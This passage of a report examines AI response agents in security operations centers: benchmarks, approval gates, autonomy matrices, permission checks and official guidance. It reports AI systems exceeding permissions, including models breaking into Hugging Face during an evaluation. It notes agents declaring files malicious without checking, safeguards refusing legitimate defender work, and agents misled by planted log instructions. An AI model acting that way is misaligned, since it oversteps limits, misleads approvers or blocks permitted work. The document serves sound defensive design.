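None of the three studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These models are much stronger than their predecessors at many other tasks, so they would probably beat the older scores, but they may not have improved equally on all three weaknesses. In SecRespond, Claude Opus gained about nine points in both detection and planning between versions 4.5 and 4.7. GPT gained ten points in detection between versions 5.4 and 5.5, but less than three in planning.

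The most relevant result on restraint comes from a test that OpenAI created after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

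That is a large improvement, but in a different kind of restraint from the one OpenSec measured. The models in OpenSec had permission to isolate any computer and sometimes chose the wrong one. An agent that stays within its permissions can still make that mistake, for example by disconnecting the payroll server.

Other published tests of recent models cover related abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any models it had released, but the tests it names, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure the ability to find and exploit software flaws. A model that understands attacks better should also recognize them better, but it may still isolate a machine without first checking what the machine is used for.

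Elastic, which sells a SIEM platform, runs a test closer to a SOC's daily work and keeps adding new models. It simulates an attack in a working copy of its product and gives every model the same 21 requests. Some require several response steps, such as confirming that a file is malicious, finding out who is on call, opening a case and starting a chat channel. The tools are real, but none of the custom response tools can isolate a machine or disable an account, so the test measures coordination more than containment.

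Elastic records which tools a model uses because some models declare a file malicious or harmless without looking it up. An answer without the necessary lookup scores at most six out of ten, even if it is correct. Skipped lookups can mislead the person approving a response, who will assume that a file described as "confirmed malicious" was checked. Asking the model to check its own work may not help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of five agent designs for judging alerts, cites earlier research in which self-checking often failed to correct unsupported conclusions.

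Elastic found that the best model varied by task. A model could reason well about a possible attack but be mediocre at choosing the right tools for a multi-step response. *Beyond Success Rate* similarly found that success in defensive investigations depended more on disciplined tool use than on how much reasoning a model did.

More reasoning also takes time. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a test by the security research group of the networking company Cisco, which had models from OpenAI and Anthropic examine about 80,000 log records and judge whether they were real or artificial. The records were artificial, and a model scored higher the more confident it was of that. Talos tried 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, each with four AI reviewers working at the same time:

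| GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting | Median score out of 100 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 6 min | $5 |
| Medium | 81.5 | 12 min | $15 |
| High | 87.25 | 17 min | $29 |
| Ultra | 96.25 | 34 min | $55 |

The best setting took longer than the 29 minutes that the average criminal intruder needs to reach a second system, by CrowdStrike's measure. Spotting artificial logs differs from judging an alert, and a single alert would involve far fewer records. But an agent that reasons for half an hour may not stop an attack any sooner than a slow human approver would. Extra effort did not always help, and every increase lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model.

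Some runs also scored well below average. At the high setting, GPT-5.6 Sol had a median score of 87.25, but one of its five runs scored 70.25. Talos recommends that a SOC repeat its tests several times, because an occasional very poor answer can do more harm than an unusually good one can offset.

### Safeguards that stop defenders

AI companies use training and filters to keep their strongest models from helping with hacking. Investigating an attack involves much of the same material, including malicious programs, stolen passwords and the attacker's commands, so the safeguards sometimes block defenders as well.

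Claude Opus 4.7 refused to examine one of the SecRespond servers. Cisco Talos had to leave Anthropic's Fable out of its main test because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though Talos was using an account from Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for recognized security professionals.

The problem has also affected a real response. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that responders to the Hugging Face break-in used language-model agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, and that the safeguards of leading models blocked some of the responders' analysis. The review labels its information about the break-in as preliminary.

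CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access to a more capable model and plans to expand the verification program. Later versions may block fewer defenders, so Talos's count is a poor estimate of how often Fable 5.2 would refuse.

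When a response agent refuses to act, the attack continues until someone notices, just as it does when nobody answers an approval request. The agent might also refuse partway through a response, for example when it reads the attacker's program after isolating two of five infected computers. A SOC that relies on an agent overnight therefore needs a second model or a person to take over if it refuses.

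### Trials in working SOCs

In field trials, analysts have mostly used language models for help with reading and writing. In a ten-month trial at one organization, 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the queries asked what a command does and 22% asked for help with writing or editing text. Only some of the analysts kept using the model. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes a more recent trial of an AI agent as an assistant in a working SOC, reports that they asked GPT-4 to explain evidence and made the decisions themselves.

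*It is Not Yet Another Tool* also summarizes a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read. These omissions resemble those in SecRespond's repair plans, and they matter if a manager approves a response after reading only the summary.

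Analysts' habits may affect the results as much as the model does. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes research in which researchers worked inside a SOC and built tools with its analysts. It cites an earlier trial of a tool that explained its AI's conclusions. Analysts seldom used the tool, and it did not make their judgments more accurate.

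To settle whether agents need an approval gate, a trial would have to count wrong containment actions during ordinary work, when most activity is harmless. The 45-analyst trial could not do this because the model could not take containment actions. *PocketAgents* (2026) tested agents that block attacks automatically, but it measured how they handled malicious activity and did not estimate how often they would block legitimate activity on a normal day.

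## Oversight rules for laboratories, vendors and customers

In their guidance on AI agents in late 2026, government agencies recommend that a person approve any action with serious consequences. They mostly let each organization decide which actions those are, and that decision largely determines how fast a security operations center's response agent can act.

### Official guidance and laboratory policies

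The most detailed advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the American partners, CISA (2026), announced it on May 1. It covers agents of every kind, including ones that approve purchases or answer customers. For actions that change systems, the agencies recommend that:

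- designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent
- a person approves high-impact actions in advance, for example system resets or the deletion of critical records
- requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them
- an agent starts with few permissions, gains more gradually and loses them after failures
- an agent that is uncertain stops and asks a person

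The agencies advise organizations to classify actions by their impact, their likelihood and how easily they can be reversed. Isolating an office laptop could count as low-impact under that test, unlike isolating a payroll server. But the agencies also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A SOC that took this literally could hardly let an agent work on any server, even with approval.

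The agencies tell organizations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. That is sensible for a purchasing agent, because a delayed purchase is usually only an inconvenience. But it is not necessarily safe for a security response agent to stop when it is uncertain, because the delay gives an attacker more time.

NIST's advice is more specific to security teams, but it is a preliminary draft. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) describe AI that recommends containment steps and people who check that the response is appropriate. They suggest confidence thresholds to show when an output is reliable enough to act on. They also want a person to be responsible for whatever an AI system does, and teams to be able to revoke a compromised agent's privileges quickly. But they also suggest automatic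 blocking and isolation against AI-enabled attacks, which can move faster than people. A SOC could cite the draft to support either keeping or removing an approval gate.

NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026, when it published the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). NIST said participants at a second workshop, in January, had offered ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance.

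Detailed controls for agents are further behind. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the US government's main catalogue of security controls to AI. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but by October it had posted only an outline for predictive AI. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes a separate program for agent standards that began in February. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also asked the public how people should supervise agents and when agents should refer a decision to a person, with answers due by March 9.

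The AI laboratories' policies deal mostly with problems other than automated response, such as which security professionals can use their models with fewer safeguards. The closest they come to a rule for response agents is Anthropic's advice that users of its coding agent review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A security vendor could apply that advice to servers, but it would still have to work out how accurate an agent should be before letting it isolate a laptop.

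### The Security Autonomy Matrix

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives security teams a way to record these decisions. The matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Many teams have no such record. Zeltser cites a SANS survey in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% used it informally, with no policy.

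Each row has an autonomy level for every type of action in the workflow. Zeltser's summary for SANS lists five types (read, write, send, spend and delete) and five levels:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI carries out each action after a person approves it.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
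- **Independent:** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterward.

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because it removes the approval gate. An agent should move to Conditional only for actions that someone can reverse before the damage spreads. A team can sometimes meet this condition by changing the action. For example, an agent can work without approval if it moves phishing emails to a recoverable quarantine instead of permanently deleting them.

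The other columns name an accountable person, the point at which someone can approve or reverse the action, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision. Every row also has an expiry date. For a hypothetical company, the row for isolating laptops might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Isolate an office laptop during a suspected attack |
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Isolate: Conditional, up to ten laptops an hour. Release: Supervised. Erase and reinstall: Advisory |
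| Accountable person | The SOC manager, by name |
| Gate | The analyst on duty reviews each isolation within 15 minutes and can reverse it. Isolations outside the limits need approval first |
| Residual risk | A healthy laptop goes offline. Isolation ends after four hours unless an analyst extends it |
| Reevaluation trigger | More than 5% of isolations in a quarter are wrong, or the vendor changes the model. Expires June 30, 2027 |

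The limits for "Conditional" have to be precise enough for software to check. The sample rules in *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* require a high-confidence EDR alert and a file that more than ten sources in Google's threat database rate as malicious. They also exclude any machine on a do-not-isolate list. The company could adopt similar conditions, but they would miss attacks that use new or legitimate files.

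The trigger in this example is a percentage because a fixed number of mistakes doesn't account for how many actions the agent took. Zeltser suggests a fixed number for an email agent, which would lose its autonomy if it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter. For an agent that isolates laptops, two mistakes would be an error rate of 50% if it had isolated four laptops, but only 0.5% if it had isolated 400.

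An expiry date forces someone to revisit the decision, but if the row expired over a holiday weekend, the agent would go back to waiting for approval when few people were there to give it. The matrix prevents nothing by itself, so Zeltser tells teams to enforce each row through their tools' permission settings, or by hand where those settings are inadequate.

### Who can carry out each rule

Earlier failures and experiments suggest eight rules for response agents. The table assigns each one to the party best able to carry it out.

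| Rule | Who carries it out | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Run a recommend-only trial first | Customer | A trial mode from the vendor and notice of model changes from the laboratory |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | Vendor builds the check; customer sets the limits | A stable way for the agent to request actions, which depends on the laboratory's model |
| Test the undo function | Vendor and customer | Time from the people whose systems are involved |
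| Cap the systems affected per hour | Vendor builds the cap; customer chooses the number | An on-call person who can raise it |
| Keep few gates, with time to review | Customer | Requests from the vendor's product that explain the consequences |
| Set cautious defaults | Vendor | Results from customers' trials |
| Publish wrong-action rates | Vendor | Customers' judgments of which actions were wrong |
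| Report harmful automatic actions | Customer and vendor | The laboratory's analysis when the model was at fault |

A laboratory plays a smaller part because it doesn't know which of a customer's servers runs the payroll, or whether a vendor has given the model a tool that can isolate that server. It can still improve the model, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers train agents in simulated environments and test them at several levels of autonomy. A laboratory could also measure how often its model contains the wrong machine, as Barnes did, and publish the result with each new version. Training is less certain to help, because Barnes's attempt to teach a small model restraint produced no clear improvement.

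Laboratories also control when a model changes and what it refuses to do. A vendor that gets no warning of a new version cannot test it before customers depend on it. Laboratories should make refusals easy for software to detect and let verified defenders finish a response that a model has begun. Looser safeguards for these defenders could also help an attacker who gets hold of a verified account.

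### Recommend-only trials

In a recommend-only trial, the agent records what it would do while people handle incidents as usual. The team later counts how many recommendations were right. Defender's audit setting works similarly, and some customers avoided the 2023 shortcut deletions because they were using it.

The length of the trial should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that an agent's precision is above some threshold. If the agent makes no mistakes in the trial, and each recommendation is independent of the others, the team needs the following number of correct recommendations:

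| Precision needed | Correct recommendations in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 91% | 32 |
| 99% | 299 |

The 20% and 91% thresholds are those calculated earlier for the hypothetical laptop (using the lower estimate of the benefit) and production server. Two correct isolations would still be a poor reason to trust an agent with laptops, because mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that mistakes backups for data theft may make no errors during the day but be wrong every night when the backups run. A trial should therefore include legitimate but infrequent events, such as a payday, a large software update and the end of a financial quarter.

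A company with one serious server alert a month would need 32 months to collect 32 recommendations, and the vendor would probably replace the model before then. Zeltser would reopen the decision after any significant change of model, so the trial might never finish. Reopening the decision is a reasonable precaution, because the same written rules had opposite effects on the two models in SOCpilot.

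A team can shorten the trial by running a new version on stored records of old incidents, which might take hours instead of months. The team can then see whether the new version makes a mistake the old one avoided, but not how an attacker would have reacted to the agent's response. Vendors can also pool results from many customers, though a customer with unusual systems would learn less from the pooled data.

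During the trial, every containment action has to wait for a person. The customer should therefore set an end date and decide beforehand what result would justify autonomy. Otherwise the trial may become permanent, as it did for the organizations that bought intrusion prevention systems and never let them block anything.

### Permissions enforced by ordinary code

If the software around a model blocks commands to isolate servers, the model cannot isolate one even if it ignores or misunderstands an instruction not to. The fixed program in SOCpilot worked this way. *PocketAgents* describes a more complete design, in which the code controls what an agent can see as well as what it can do.

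Each agent in this design consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may run. A prompt explains how to investigate. A context file holds facts about the network, such as trusted destinations, because a large transfer may be theft from one machine but a scheduled backup from another.

The model searches the logs and writes a report in a fixed format. Ordinary code then makes up to three checks before anything happens:

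1. The report contains the required fields in the right form.
2. The manifest lists the requested action.
3. The target appears in the records the agent retrieved.

The third check would stop an agent from blocking an address it had made up, but the prototype enforces only the first two checks during a response. The researchers perform the third afterward.

The researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated attack on a small company network. The agents blocked the attack in 13. In four, the model wrote an analysis, but the software blocked nothing because the code rejected the report for being in the wrong format. In the remaining trial, the agent decided not to act. A vendor could reduce the number of format failures by letting the model correct its report once and then passing it to an analyst.

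The researchers did not test prompt injection, but the design limits the damage it could do. An attacker who planted instructions in a log might cause an agent to block the wrong address, but could not make it delete a server, because these agents could only block traffic.

In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it permission to change files almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies recommend preventing agents from changing their own permissions and checking permissions before every action, since a check made only at startup can be out of date.

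These permissions limit the harm a mistake can do more than they reduce the number of mistakes, because an agent that may isolate laptops can still isolate a healthy one. If the equipment list misclassifies a production server as a laptop, the code will let the agent isolate that too, so the customer has to keep the list accurate.

### Tested undo and hourly caps

An undo button needs to work under the conditions that a mistake creates, and Cloudflare's did not during the R2 outage. A customer can check for similar problems by isolating a test laptop and a test server every few months and timing how long it takes to release them. The customer should run at least one test as if the SOC's usual sign-in service were offline.

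These rehearsals take staff time, and tests on production servers may interrupt work. Test machines are safer but may lack the connections that make production servers hard to restore. Vendors should test the most common configurations before release, and customers can then concentrate on what is unusual about their own.

Reversing an automated action also doesn't recover what people lost while the system was offline. If an agent isolates the payroll server at midnight and someone releases it at noon, the server may be fine but the salaries are late. When a team assigns an autonomy level, it should therefore consider both whether someone can reverse a mistake and how quickly they will notice and reverse it.

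A cap on the number of systems an agent can affect in an hour gives people time to notice a mistake. With a cap of ten laptops an hour, a mistake caught within the first hour would create 50 minutes of help desk work, compared with 250 hours in the earlier example of 3,000 laptops.

The cap is most harmful during a large attack. If ransomware reached 60 laptops at once, the agent would isolate ten immediately, and the last ten would wait five hours. An attacker could also trigger alerts on ten unimportant machines to use up the cap. The software should call a person as soon as the agent reaches the cap, and let that person raise it for the whole incident with one decision. Setting a separate cap for each office or department would also make it harder for an attacker to use them all up.

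### Few gates and cautious defaults

A SOC can keep approval meaningful by asking for it rarely, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. It can also explain the consequences in each prompt, although the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took about twice as long to decide when given such explanations.

That extra time is acceptable if there are few requests. Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes on each. In the earlier queueing model, 12 requests in an eight-hour shift take up a quarter of the analyst's time, and each waits a little over three minutes on average. With 40 requests, the average wait is 50 minutes. The customer has to reserve that analyst's time, because someone who is also investigating other alerts will take longer to answer.

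The agencies' guidance suggests a way to handle the remaining requests. It recommends that several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Anthropic's automated check caught many more dangerous commands than its testers did, so a second model can be a useful reviewer. But two agents may agree on the same mistake if neither has the backup schedule.

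Approvers who rarely see a request may also lose practice. A customer can test them by occasionally inserting a request it knows is wrong, after making sure the software won't carry it out even if it is approved. This would show how often approvers catch mistakes, which ordinary approval logs cannot. The customer also needs to decide what happens when nobody answers a request, for example by adopting a fallback like Sophos's.

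Defaults matter most for customers who never change them. A vendor has little evidence of how a new response agent will behave on each network, so it is reasonable to start with disruptive actions turned off, as CrowdStrike does. But leaving them off can keep customers in danger while actions wait for approval, as Microsoft found before it changed its default for removing files.

Because a single default for every action would be too crude, vendors could let agents take low-regret actions from the start and require approval for the rest. After 90 days, the product could show the customer how its recommendations had turned out and offer to remove particular approval requirements. A small SOC could then decide in a few minutes instead of designing a policy from scratch. The vendor would have an interest in recommending more autonomy, so the customer should be able to inspect the cases behind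 the offer.

### Published error rates and incident reports

To set sensible limits, a customer needs to know how often an agent is wrong on each type of machine, because the overall error rate can be much lower than the rate for one type. If an agent isolates 10,000 laptops and makes 100 mistakes, then isolates 100 servers and makes 20, its overall error rate is about 1.2%, but its error rate on servers is 20%.

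Vendors should publish separate results for each action and type of target, with the number of cases and the model version. They should also report how many attacks the agent missed, because an agent can look accurate by rarely acting, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in OpenSec.

The vendor needs customers' help to count mistakes. When an analyst releases a laptop from isolation, the release alone doesn't show whether the isolation was wrong or the cleanup was finished. The vendor could add a short question at release to record the reason, though some analysts would just click the first answer. A customer with an unusual network could also have a much higher error rate than the published average. That customer could use the published figures to decide how long a trial to run, but would still need to run one.

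Rates also give little information about how a rare but serious mistake happened. Cloudflare's account of the R2 outage lets other companies check whether their own recovery tools depend on the service they are meant to restore. A similar account of a response agent's mistake could help everyone who uses the same product or model. Customers could report any automatic action that stopped, say, more than 100 hours of work or endangered someone. The vendor could then warn other customers and, if the model seemed to have caused the mistake, tell the laboratory.

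Companies have good reasons not to report errors, since a report could become evidence in a lawsuit or help attackers provoke the same response. Confidential reports to the vendor or to an industry center such as FS-ISAC would reduce both risks, particularly if the public version appeared after a fix. A voluntary system would still miss many cases, so customers could require their vendors by contract to disclose serious errors.

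### Whether strict gates help attackers

Rules that delay or restrict an agent share a weakness in that attackers do not have to follow them. Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* (2026) argues that slow intervention is now a company's greatest vulnerability. In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, warns that a team can automate a whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person. Slankamenac would let agents isolate single laptops with little or no approval, and would have business leaders decide where they can tolerate errors in perhaps 1% or 2% of actions.

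The formula for acting without approval supports this view when attacks are fast. If an automated attacker could do $200,000 of damage during the wait, the same as the cost of wrongly isolating the hypothetical production server, the threshold for isolating it without approval would fall from 91% to 50%. Even the models in OpenSec, which were right about 70% of the time, would then do less harm on average by acting than by waiting, so a company that required approval because the agent was often wrong could lose more than it saved.

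That 70% is probably too high for servers in a working SOC. But if the attacker is fast enough, letting an agent act without approval can make sense even when the agent is inaccurate, so a rule that always requires approval for servers will sometimes be wrong.

However, the fastest response may not need a language model. Microsoft's attack disruption isolated the computer at QNET in about two minutes, while the most accurate setting in the Cisco Talos test took 34 minutes. A SOC can let proven detectors contain familiar attacks immediately and require approval for the agent's more disruptive proposals. The approval step then does not delay the first containment.

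The remaining attacks are those that established detectors miss. Here an agent's flexibility is most valuable and requiring approval does the most harm, so a customer could let the agent take a mild, temporary action while it asks a person about a stronger one. Palo Alto Networks similarly recommends restricting an attacker's privileges on a workstation instead of disconnecting the whole machine, although it sells software that restricts privileges in this way.

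If an agent suspected that someone was stealing data from the payroll server, it could block the server's connection to one outside address for 30 minutes and call the head of payroll. The block would give the head of payroll half an hour to consider isolating the server, and would interrupt one transfer if the agent was wrong. An attacker might switch to another address, so the agent would also need permission to block a few more. The customer would have to decide in advance which connections the server can lose, and whether that changes on the night before payday.
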